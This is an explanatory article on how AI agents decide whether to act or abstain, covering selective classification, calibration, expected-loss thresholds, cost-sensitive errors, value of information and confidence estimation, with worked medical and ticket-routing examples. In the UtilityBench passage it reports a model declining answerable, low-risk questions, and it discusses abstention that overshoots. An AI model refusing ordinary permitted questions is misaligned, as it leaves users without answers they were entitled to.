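# Splitting an AI agent's decisions into solving, estimating confidence and abstaining

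## The three parts of a decision to act or abstain

In machine learning, abstention means that a system withholds an answer or an action because it may be wrong. Since the 1950s, engineers have designed recognition machines that can abstain. The same ability now matters for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf. An agent that can abstain has to find an answer, estimate how likely that answer is to be right, and decide whether acting on it is worth the risk. One model can do all three in a single pass, or a designer can give each job to a separate component.

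### A medical question

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, used it to study how language models weigh risk, because a wrong diagnosis or treatment can do serious harm and a doctor may be the better judge of an uncertain case. Suppose an agent receives a question like these that describes a patient and lists four possible drugs. It may answer or pass the question to a doctor.

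The *solver* is the model, or the call to a model, that produces the candidate answer, here drug B. The *confidence estimator* assigns that answer a score for how likely it is to be correct, say 0.80. The estimator may be the solver itself, asked for a percentage, another model, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the solver's internal activations. The *decision rule* turns the score and a set of payoffs into "act" or "abstain" and requires no medical knowledge.

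| Part | Input | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | The question and its four options | "B" |
| Confidence estimator | The question, the options and the candidate "B" | 0.80 |
| Decision rule | 0.80 and the payoffs | "Act" or "abstain" |

The payoffs are the scores for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, written (s_cor, s_inc, s_ref). In one setting, Wu and colleagues used (1, −8, 0), so a wrong answer loses eight times as many points as a correct one gains. At a confidence of 0.80, the expected score from answering is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × (−8) = −0.80. Abstaining scores 0, so the rule returns "abstain" and the doctor gets the question. In another of their settings, (8, −1, 0), the same answer from the solver and the same confidence from the estimator give an expected score of 6.2, so the agent should recommend drug B.

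The *threshold* is the lowest confidence at which the rule returns "act". It is about 0.89 for (1, −8, 0) and about 0.11 for (8, −1, 0).

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two situations in which a model is likely to err, and either could explain why the score is 0.80 and not 1. In the first, called ambiguity, the model cannot recover the right answer from the information it has. For instance, the patient's symptoms fit two diseases, and the description leaves out the blood test that would tell them apart. More training data would not help in this situation. In the second, called novelty, the case differs too much from anything in the training data. A good estimator should lower its score in both.

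### Coverage and selective risk

A single question cannot show whether an agent abstains well. Suppose instead that the agent faces 100 questions, answers 60 of them, gets 6 of those wrong, and passes the other 40 to the doctor. Its *coverage*, the share of cases in which it acts, is 60%. Its *selective risk*, the error rate among the cases in which it acts, is 6 out of 60, or 10%. If the solver would have got 25 wrong when forced to answer all 100, then abstaining avoided 19 errors. It also sent the doctor 21 questions that the agent would have answered correctly.

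Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define both quantities for a pair of functions (f, g). For a case x, f(x) is the answer, and g(x) is 1 if the system acts and 0 if it abstains. With y as the true answer, and a loss ℓ that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

In the medical example this gives 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10.

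Coverage and selective risk each mean little alone, because an agent can lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified about 93.5% of them correctly. At 97.8% coverage, the error rate on the accepted images was 5.7%. It fell to 1.5% at 84.7% coverage and to 0.9% at 78.6%. A plot of such pairs is called a risk-coverage curve.

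A fair comparison of two systems therefore compares their error rates when both act on the same share of cases, or at *matched coverage*. The same paper tests two confidence scores on a single classifier for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. One score was the largest value in the network's final output layer. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, measures how much the output varies when the network runs several times with random units switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the output-layer score and more than 20% with the dropout score. Both runs used the same solver, so the whole difference came from the estimator.

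### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimator can be good in two ways. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches how often answers are correct, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. An estimator can have either property without the other.

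A model that answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help it choose which questions to answer. Any threshold up to 0.70 lets all 100 answers through, and any higher threshold blocks them all. If the designer wants 50% coverage, the agent has to pick its 50 questions at random, and its expected selective risk stays at 30%. The 70% figure is still enough to show whether answering is worthwhile overall. With payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −8 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the agent should answer nothing, since answering everything would score 70 − 240 = −170.

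Another model might also get 70 of the 100 right, but assign 99% confidence to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Its ranking is perfect because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so a threshold of 0.97 would give 70% coverage with no errors. But the confidence values are badly wrong, since answers with a stated confidence of 95% are never correct. Under (1, −8, 0), a decision rule that treats these values as accurate probabilities uses a threshold of 0.89, acts on all 100 answers, and scores −170. A system that never acts scores 0, which is the *always-abstain baseline*. A policy that scores below this baseline does harm on the stated payoffs.

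The model with the perfect ranking is easier to repair than the model that always outputs 70%. *Recalibration* fits a map from raw scores to probabilities on cases with known answers. For the first model, the map would turn 99% into 100% and 95% into 0%, and the agent would then score 70 on similar questions. Recalibration can't help the second model, because any map would still give every answer the same probability. The designer would need a new source of information about which answers are right.

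The property a system needs from its confidence score depends partly on its decision rule. Geifman and El-Yaniv need the score only to rank cases coherently, because they set the threshold from labelled examples. A rule that computes expected scores from the payoffs needs actual probabilities.

Real systems can choose to solve about the right share of problems and still make many wrong choices. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. They counted a maths problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned from explanations written by a stronger model. It chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were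 correct. Always choosing to solve would have been correct 81.8% of the time, slightly more often than the trained model.

### Abstention, refusal and deferral

Writers on language models often use "abstention" for every case in which a model declines to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as "the refusal to answer a query" and lists three grounds for it: the query may be ambiguous or unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy.

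Abstention in the narrower sense used here depends on the chance of error. Refusing a request because it is not allowed is a different act and has little to do with confidence. A model that declines to explain how to break into a house may know how to do it, and raising its accuracy gives it no reason to comply. Wen and colleagues note that alignment with human values is hard to model in terms of confidence. An ambiguous question falls somewhere between the two. Insofar as the ambiguity makes any single answer less likely to be the wanted one, it should lower the confidence score, and the decision rule can handle it as usual. These three grounds for not answering are less separate inside a model than this division suggests. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found that altering a small model's activations to change its behaviour on one of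 them also affected the other two.

*Deferral* is abstention in which the case passes to a person or another system. The medical agent defers when it sends the question to a doctor. If it replied "I don't know" to the patient, it would abstain without deferring. This difference affects the payoffs. Wu and colleagues set the score for abstaining to 0, reasoning that it avoids both gain and loss. In a hospital, the doctor's time costs money and the doctor's answer has value, so the true value of a deferral can be positive or negative. *Learning with Rejection* gives two examples of the cost of abstaining, which are further medical tests and a call that an automated phone system routes to a human representative.

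### From the reject option to language models

This ability, which engineers first called the reject option, comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading worn or noisy print as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a weight to each consequence of the machine's decisions, and the best machine has the lowest expected loss. Chow's design already separated the probability estimate from the decision. It had a computer for conditional probability densities, a channel for each character, a separate channel for rejection, and a comparison network.

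*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimum rule for rejecting inputs and the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Under this rule, the machine rejects an input when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold. The rule is optimal only with the true probabilities, which no working system has. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported that this worked better on remote-sensing images.

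El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, introduced the term "selective classification" and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can reach from a limited training sample. They focused especially on classifiers that must never err, assuming that at least one candidate rule is perfect. The best strategy is to keep every candidate rule that fits all the training examples and answer only where those rules all agree. Coverage then approaches 100% as the sample grows if the set of candidates is finite, but is not guaranteed to if the set is infinite. For linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution of cases on which any learner that guarantees zero error has to abstain every time.

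They also describe three ways to state the goal of a selective classifier. The designer can assign penalties to errors and abstentions, fix the coverage and minimise the risk, or fix the risk and maximise the coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv, who brought selective classification to deep neural networks, chose to fix the risk. They argued that penalties are often hard to specify, and gave the example of an autopilot that may disengage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) presents both the fixed-risk and fixed-coverage forms of the problem.

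An image classifier outputs a number for each class in a fixed list, so every answer comes with a raw confidence score. A language model writes free text, such as "B", "B, but I am not sure" or "ask a doctor", and can solve, estimate and decide within one stretch of output. Wu and colleagues separated the three again, calling them downstream task, confidence estimation and expected-value reasoning. They suspected that models can weigh expected values but fail to do so when a task requires the other two at the same time.

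### Why separate the parts

If one model can read the question and the payoffs and return either "B" or "ask a doctor", the benefit of splitting the work is not obvious. Hendrickx and colleagues call this an integrated design and see an advantage in it, because training can adjust the answering and the abstaining to each other. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought it reasonable to assume that the best performance requires training the classifier f together with g, the function that decides when to abstain. They worked with an already trained classifier as a first step.

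The main reason to separate the parts is control. A designer can add an estimator and a decision rule to an existing solver without retraining it, and can adjust the rule when the stakes change without changing the model. If an antidote for drug B became available and the penalty for a wrong answer fell from 8 to 2, the threshold would drop from 0.89 to 0.67, and the agent would answer the question it previously abstained on. When the agent gives a harmful answer, a reviewer can check whether the solver chose badly, the estimator scored a poor answer too high, or the rule used the wrong payoffs. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a reviewer cannot distinguish the effects of the components in an integrated design.

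They call a rejector "separated" if it is a filter that doesn't use the predictor's answer. Such a filter is easy to build but can't account for the predictor's particular mistakes. They would call the estimator in the medical example "dependent", because it scores the candidate "B". A dependent estimator can respond to an ambiguous case, but the whole system is then only as good as the estimator's confidence score.

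Experiments on language models support both separating and combining these skills. Wu and colleagues found that models generally scored best with a separate call for each skill when errors carried a high penalty. Yang and colleagues found that the estimator did better when it shared the solver's weights. A model trained by reinforcement learning to judge which maths problems it could solve reached a macro-F1 of 0.84 to 0.85, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for separate adapters and probes. Macro-F1 weighs the "solve" and "delegate" decisions equally. But training shared weights can also damage the model's ability to solve problems. When Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on bare "solve" or "delegate" labels, the models kept on average only about a third of their original performance in maths.

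Separation can also raise an agent's score in two different ways. It may help the agent tell its good answers from its bad ones, or it may only make the agent act less. Under (1, −8, 0), a solver that is right 70% of the time loses 1.7 points per answer on average, so it gains by abstaining more often even if it picks the cases at random. A designer could get this second effect far more easily by raising the confidence threshold for acting.

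## The decision rule: comparing expected losses

The payoffs determine how high the threshold should be. Let p be the probability that the solver's candidate is correct. If the agent acts, it scores s_cor with probability p and s_inc with probability 1 − p. If it abstains, it scores s_ref. To get the highest expected score, it should act when

p · s_cor + (1 − p) · s_inc ≥ s_ref

Collecting the terms in p gives p · (s_cor − s_inc) ≥ s_ref − s_inc. A correct answer scores more than a wrong one, so both sides can be divided by s_cor − s_inc:

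act when p ≥ t, where t = (s_ref − s_inc) / (s_cor − s_inc)

At p = t, acting and abstaining have the same expected score. The four payoff settings that Wu and colleagues used give these thresholds:

| Payoffs (s_cor, s_inc, s_ref) | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −8, 0) | 8 / 9 | 0.889 |
| (1, −4, 0) | 4 / 5 | 0.8 |
| (4, −1, 0) | 1 / 5 | 0.2 |
| (8, −1, 0) | 1 / 9 | 0.111 |

Under the last two settings, an agent should never abstain on a question with four options, because the most likely option always has a probability of at least 0.25. Wu and colleagues set the boundary between high and low risk at (3, −1, 0), where the threshold is exactly 0.25 and a random guess scores zero on average.

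This is Chow's rule in different units. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the version with costs, in which the classifier should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1, a rejection costs c and a correct answer costs nothing, the payoffs are (0, −1, −c) and the confidence threshold is 1 − c. The rule picks the option with the higher expected payoff in each case, so no other policy using the same probabilities can have a higher expected total.

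Only the ratio of the two differences in the formula matters. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that the best decisions stay the same if a designer multiplies every payoff by the same positive number or adds the same constant to each. For example, adding 3 to each of (1, −3, 0) and dividing by 4 gives (1, 0, 0.75), and both have a threshold of 0.75. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes both versions among its prompts for language models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) starts from a threshold τ and sets the payoffs to (1 − τ, −τ, 0), so the expected payoff of answering is p − τ. These changes do move the always-abstain baseline, which is 0 per question under (1, −3, 0) and 0.75 under (1, 0, 0.75).

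### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 cases in three groups. The solver is right with probability 0.98 in 600 cases, 0.85 in 240 and 0.50 in 160. The payoffs are (1, −8, 0).

| Cases | Probability of being right | Expected right | Expected wrong | Score if the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.98 | 588 | 12 | 492 |
| 240 | 0.85 | 204 | 36 | −84 |
| 160 | 0.50 | 80 | 80 | −560 |

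An agent that acts on everything is right 87.2% of the time and scores −152, which is worse than never acting. With a threshold of 0.889, it acts only on the first group and scores 492, at 60% coverage and a selective risk of 2%. Acting on the middle group would lose points, even though the solver gets 85% of it right.

If the confidence estimator overrates the middle group at 0.95, the agent acts on that group too and the score falls to 408. The solver and the rule are unchanged, so the loss of 84 points comes entirely from the estimator.

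Now suppose the agent loses half a point for each abstention, because a doctor has to spend time on the case. With s_ref = −0.5, the threshold falls to 7.5 / 9, or 0.833, and the agent should act on the middle group. It then gains 408 points from acting and loses 80 from its 160 abstentions, for a total of 328. If it still abstained on the middle group, it would score 292. A designer who ignores the doctor's time would make the agent abstain too often.

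### What a wrong confidence costs

Compared with abstaining, acting changes the expected score by

p · s_cor + (1 − p) · s_inc − s_ref = (s_cor − s_inc) · (p − t)

An error in the estimated confidence loses points only when the estimate and the true probability p fall on opposite sides of the threshold t. The agent then makes the wrong choice and loses (s_cor − s_inc) times the distance between p and t. In the middle group, the loss is 9 × (0.889 − 0.85) = 0.35 points per case, or 84 points over 240 cases.

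The size of an estimator's error is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Rating the middle group at 0.90 instead of 0.85 is an error of only 0.05, but it loses 84 points. Rating the last group at 0.88 instead of 0.50 is an error of 0.38, but it loses nothing because the agent still abstains. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same fact to avoid estimating probabilities at all. When the loss for a rejection is 0.2, a classifier only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, not its exact value.

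That shortcut works only while the payoffs stay fixed. If the penalty for a wrong answer fell from 8 to 4, the threshold would drop to 0.8. The agent would then act on the last group, which the estimator rates at 0.88, and lose 240 points.

The two kinds of wrong choice also have different maximum losses. Under (1, −8, 0), acting on an answer that is certain to be wrong loses 8 points compared with abstaining, while abstaining on an answer that is certain to be right loses 1 point compared with acting. Overconfidence is therefore more dangerous than underconfidence under these payoffs, but less dangerous under (8, −1, 0), where the two losses are swapped.

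*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) applies the same formula to models' decisions, but uses the model's stated confidence instead of the true probability. This gives the loss from decisions that don't fit the model's own confidence. At a threshold of 0.889, a model that always answers and always states 99% confidence would have no such loss, even if it was often wrong and scored far below zero.

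### Routing support tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applies the rule to an IT help desk, where a system either sends a ticket to one of eight queues or defers to a person. A correct routing has a loss of 0, a deferral 1 and a wrong routing 5. In the payoff notation this is (0, −5, −1), which gives a threshold of 0.80. Gupta split 47,837 public tickets into 33,486 for training, 4,784 for choosing a threshold and 9,567 for the final test.

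The main solver was logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, applied to the words and word pairs in each ticket. Routing every ticket gave a loss of 0.763 per ticket on the test set. Gupta compared five thresholds on the middle set, and 0.60 gave the lowest loss. On the test set, that threshold reduced the loss by 38.1%, to 0.472. The share of all tickets that went to the wrong queue fell from 15.3% to 3.5%, and the system still routed 70.5% of tickets itself.

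The loss fell because the system used confidence scores to defer the tickets that the classifier was likely to get wrong. Deferring the same share of tickets at random would have raised the loss to about 0.83, because routing the average ticket had a lower expected loss than deferring it.

The best threshold was 0.60 rather than the theoretical 0.80 because the classifier was underconfident. Gupta's coverage and accuracy figures imply that the classifier was right on about 85% of tickets with scores between 0.60 and 0.70, so routing them was worthwhile. It was right on about 73% of tickets between 0.50 and 0.60, which is below the break-even point. A designer who applied the 0.80 threshold to the raw scores would have had an average loss of 0.556 per ticket. Choosing the threshold on labelled cases compensated for the classifier's underconfidence.

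Gupta also tested four language models as solvers on 1,000 of the tickets, with and without examples in the prompt. The models were small, most were about two years old, and the best reached 47.7% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, when given examples, reported 100% confidence on every ticket and was right on 45.9%. After recalibration, Gupta applied the 0.80 threshold. Seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt deferred every ticket, for a loss of 1 per ticket. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 tickets, all correctly, for an average loss of 0.981. Routing everything with GPT-4o-mini would have lost about 2.7 per ticket, so the rule prevented a large loss, but only by deferring every ticket. The trained classifiers had learned from tens of thousands of labelled tickets, while the prompts gave at most 24 examples and no definitions of the categories, so the comparison doesn't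 show that language models are bad at this task in general.

The losses of 0, 1 and 5 are illustrative, and Gupta later tested 16 combinations. A policy chosen on the middle set beat both trivial policies, routing everything and deferring everything, in 14 of them. It reduced the loss by only 2.4% relative to the better trivial policy when a deferral was set at 1 and a wrong routing at 2, because routing everything already gave a low loss. The largest reduction, 47.4%, came with values of 1.5 and 10, where the two trivial policies had almost the same loss. The study assumes that the person who receives a ticket always sorts it correctly.

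### Errors of unequal cost

So far, every wrong answer has had the same penalty. Elkan's formulation drops this assumption. Let C(i, j) be the cost of acting as if i is true when j is true, and let P(j | x) be the probability of j given the case x. The best choice is the i that minimises

Σ_j P(j | x) · C(i, j)

Abstention can be one of the choices, with its own costs.

The probability that a candidate answer is correct may not be enough to decide whether to act on it, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose drug B is right for each of two patients with probability 0.90, and that a correct prescription scores 1. If the drug is wrong for the first patient, it has no effect and scores −2, so the expected score from prescribing it is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. If it is wrong for the second patient, it makes the disease much worse and scores −30, so the expected score is 0.90 − 3.00 =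 −2.10. The agent's confidence is 0.90 and accurate in both cases, but the agent should prescribe drug B only to the first patient.

Unequal losses can also change which answer is best. If drug A would score 0.5 for the second patient whichever disease they have, the agent should choose it, even though drug B is probably the better drug. A decision rule that can only accept or block the solver's candidate would miss this option. A rule that could find it would need the probability of each disease and the score of each drug for each disease.

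In Elkan's example of a credit card company, costs vary with the size of the transaction. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Declining a fraudulent transaction gains $20, and declining a legitimate one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. For an amount of x dollars, the company should approve when the probability that the transaction is legitimate is at least (x + 20) / (1.02x + 40). This threshold is 0.85 for $100 and 0.96 for $1,000, so the company should approve a transaction that is 90% likely to be legitimate if it is for $100 but not if it is for $1,000.

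The cost of an error is often not known in advance, unlike the amount of a card transaction. Elkan's posting *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) describes work with Zadrozny on this problem, in which a system has to learn separate estimators for probabilities and costs. Elkan recommended separating the decision from the learning, by training on the data as given and then computing the decisions from the estimated probabilities. He argued that changing the proportions of the classes in the training data, which was a common way to make a classifier sensitive to costs, has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods.

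### UtilityBench

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, gave a separate error cost to each of 15,000 questions. Half come from 17 existing datasets and have a definite answer. The other half lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, and the right response is to decline. A correct answer scores 1, as does declining an unanswerable question. A wrong answer scores −L, where L depends on the question, and declining an answerable question scores −C_R, normally −2. For an answerable question, the rule is to answer when

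p ≥ (L − C_R) / (1 + L)

This is the earlier formula with s_cor = 1, s_inc = −L and s_ref = −C_R.

Lei and colleagues set the loss for each error by showing language models four questions at a time and asking which would have the worst and the mildest consequences if someone relied on a wrong answer. They combined these choices into a single scale and fixed its median at 2. The losses range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.12. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking by 25 master's and doctoral students, so the two groups agreed fairly well on which errors are worse. The absolute size of the losses, however, depends on the choice of 2 as the median.

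The payoff for abstaining has a large effect on the confidence threshold for answering. One question describes two cocktails and asks what kind of drink they have in common. The penalty is 1.07 for a wrong answer and 2 for abstaining, so the threshold is negative and a model should answer at any confidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash declined. It also declined a question about when evidence counts as hearsay, which has an error penalty of 4.77 and a threshold of 0.48. These thresholds assume the question is answerable. If there is a probability u that it is not, declining is worth u − (1 − u) · C_R, where C_R is the penalty for abstaining. At the median error penalty of 2, the threshold is 0 for a question that is certainly answerable, but 0.5 when u is one half.

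Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, telling each to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. They did not test a system that applies the formula. To compute their main metric, UtilityAUC, which runs from 0 to 1, they replaced a model's lowest-scored responses with abstentions, a few more at each step, and averaged the payoff over all the steps. In the main test, every answer had a score of 1 and every abstention a score of 0, so the results mostly reflect the models' own choices about when to answer.

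| Model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most answerable questions correctly, but Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC. Part of Gemini's advantage comes from the test's design, since half of the questions reward declining to answer, and few real workloads are like that.

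A prompt that asked models to consider the consequences of an error before answering gave mixed results. Compared with the simpler instruction, it raised UtilityAUC for DeepSeek V4 Flash from 0.727 to 0.749 but lowered it for three other models, including Qwen3.7 Plus, which fell from 0.768 to 0.666. The prompt didn't specify the loss from an error, so each model had to estimate that loss and its own confidence as well as work out the answer.

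### Paying for more information

Besides acting or abstaining, an agent can often gather more information by ordering a test, searching a database or asking the user a question. The value of this information is the expected score after receiving it minus the expected score of the best choice now. The agent should gather the information when its value exceeds the penalty for gathering it.

In the 1,000-case example, suppose a test gives the right verdict on the solver's answer 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Without the test, the agent does best to abstain on a case in the middle group, which scores 0. With the test, it can act if the result is favourable and abstain otherwise. The probability that the answer is right and the result is favourable is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, and the probability that the answer is wrong and the result is favourable is 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015. The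 expected score is 0.765 − 8 × 0.015 = 0.645, so the test is worth 0.645 points.

The same test helps far less in the other two groups. It raises the expected score from 0.82 to 0.866 in the first group and from 0 to 0.05 in the last. If each test deducts 0.1 points, the agent should run it only for the middle group, which raises its total score from 492 to about 623.

The option to test replaces the single threshold with two. Given the loss assigned to testing, the agent should abstain when its confidence is below about 0.53, test between 0.53 and 0.97, and act without testing above 0.97. Doctors know this two-threshold rule from the work of Pauker and Kassirer. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* calls the lower limit the test threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold, and both depend on the accuracy of the test.

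*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into agents that can ask the user questions. The language model assigns probabilities to what the user might want and proposes several questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each possible answer, it re-estimates these probabilities and works out how good the best action would then be. The agent asks the most valuable question if its expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

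The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess animals, diagnose diseases, recommend flights and shop online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One of those alternatives kept asking questions until the model's confidence passed a threshold, which had to be retuned for every task and every penalty for asking. The new method needs no tuning of this kind, but it depends on the model's own probabilities. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

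A designer still has to decide how heavily to penalize demands on the user's attention. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a message has no penalty up to a set number of words, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice that length.

### Who sets the payoffs

The formula turns payoffs into a threshold, but someone has to choose the payoffs. Medical researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, there is no consensus on how best to determine the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile, which depends on how ill the patient is and on how individual doctors and informed patients weigh the risks. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how doctors usually weigh the harms by intuition. They may treat malaria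 even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

The company that deploys an AI agent will often set the payoffs, while users bear most of the harm from a wrong answer. If the company counts only its own losses, it will set the penalty for wrong answers too low, and the agent will act too often. Applying the rule won't reveal this mistake, because the agent's decisions will be optimal for the payoffs it was given.

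Some errors in the payoffs don't change the agent's decisions. In the 1,000-case example, with abstention at 0, any penalty between about 5.7 and 49 leads to the same decisions as a penalty of 8. At a penalty of 4, the agent would also act on the middle group, which would lose 84 points at the true payoffs. Like an error in confidence, an error in the payoffs matters only for cases whose probability lies between the threshold in use and the correct one. A rough estimate of the penalty may be enough when few cases fall between the two thresholds.

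Payoffs are easy to misstate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* corrects an error in a preprint by Kalai and colleagues (2025), whose sample instruction tells a model to answer only above 75% confidence but penalizes mistakes by 2 points. A 75% threshold requires a penalty of 3 points. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at about 67%, so a model that is 70% confident should abstain according to the stated threshold but answer according to the penalty.

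Elkan found a subtler error in a well-known dataset on German bank loans. Its cost table assigns 5 to approving a customer who defaults, 1 to rejecting a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But rejecting an applicant has the same effect on the bank's money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for rejection should be equal. The table counts a missed profit as a cost without counting an earned profit as a gain. It still gives the right threshold, 5/6, but its totals are wrong. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer for each of the four outcomes with a bank that has four customers who all repay. The true difference between them is 8, but the table gives 6. Elkan recommends measuring every payoff as a gain or loss from the agent's position before the decision.

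Designers who can't specify the payoffs can limit the reject rates instead, as in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). The best policy under a limit on errors or abstentions is often still a threshold on expected loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* shows that, to maximize coverage within a fixed selective risk, a classifier should accept cases below the threshold, reject those above it, and choose randomly for cases exactly at it. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) finds a similar correspondence between limiting abstentions and setting a fixed penalty for each one.

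Such a limit therefore implies a set of payoffs, even if nobody writes them down. If a manager in the 1,000-case example demands 84% coverage, the agent has to act on the middle group. If abstaining scores 0, this policy is best only when a wrong answer loses between 1 and about 5.7 times as much as a correct one gains. A manager who believes a wrong answer loses 8 times as much should accept lower coverage.

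## How the confidence estimate is made, and where it misleads

The decision rule depends on the probability that the candidate answer is correct. Designers can't observe this probability directly, so they have to estimate it from indirect signals, such as the probabilities the solver assigned to the words in its answer, the confidence score it outputs when prompted, how often it produces the same answer across repeated attempts, its internal activations, or another model's assessment of the answer.

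### Sources of confidence

A language model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each one. The product of these *token probabilities* is the probability of the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that designers often use the geometric mean instead, because long answers have low products. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. This score requires no extra computation, but many commercial providers don't release token probabilities. The score also depends on wording, because a model that could give either the brand name or the generic name of the right drug splits the probability between them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model that reasons at length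 before answering has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final line, so the tokens in that line have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right.

*P(True)*, a method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), shows the model its candidate answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability of the token "true". This takes one short extra call and still requires token probabilities, but the exact wording of the answer matters less.

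*Stated confidence* is the number a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. This method works with any model that returns text, and takes from a few tokens to a paragraph of reasoning about what might be wrong. The number can change with the phrasing of the request. It also depends on both how much information the model has about its own uncertainty and how accurately it expresses that information.

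*Agreement among samples* requires running the solver several times on the same question and counting how often it reaches the same answer. This also needs only text, but every sample is another full solution. If the true rate of agreement is 80%, an estimate from 10 extra samples has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and one from 100 extra samples still has an error of 4 points. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, extends the idea to free text. A second model groups the responses by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. With p_k as the share of responses in group k, the entropy is

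H = −Σ_k p_k · ln p_k

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's responses to the same question vary in meaning. It is 0 if all the responses mean the same thing and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. Because it describes the whole set of responses, it gives the same value to the common answer and the rare one. It is also not a probability, so a designer has to convert it before comparing it with a threshold computed from payoffs.

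Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found a way to use agreement with less computation. They generate only two responses to each of several hundred questions and record whether the answers match. One match or mismatch is weak evidence about a single question, but the average over many similar questions is an unbiased estimate of their rate of agreement. A small model can learn to predict that rate from one response, so the deployed system doesn't have to sample repeatedly.

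A *probe* reads the solver's hidden states, the internal activations from which it computes its next token. Zollo and colleagues' version applies logistic regression to the hidden state at the last token of the response. A probe adds almost no computation at run time, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of training cases. Where the internals weren't accessible, Zollo and colleagues passed the question and response through a small open model and used its hidden state instead.

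A *verifier* is a separate call that receives the question and the candidate answer and judges whether the answer is correct. It may use the same model as the solver or a different one. If it reasons through the problem, it can use as much computation as the solver. A verifier that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" gives the decision rule only two possible scores, so an adjustable threshold requires a graded score instead.

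| Source | Access needed | Extra work per case |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens to a paragraph |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | Text | Several full solutions |
| Probe | Hidden states and training cases | Almost none |
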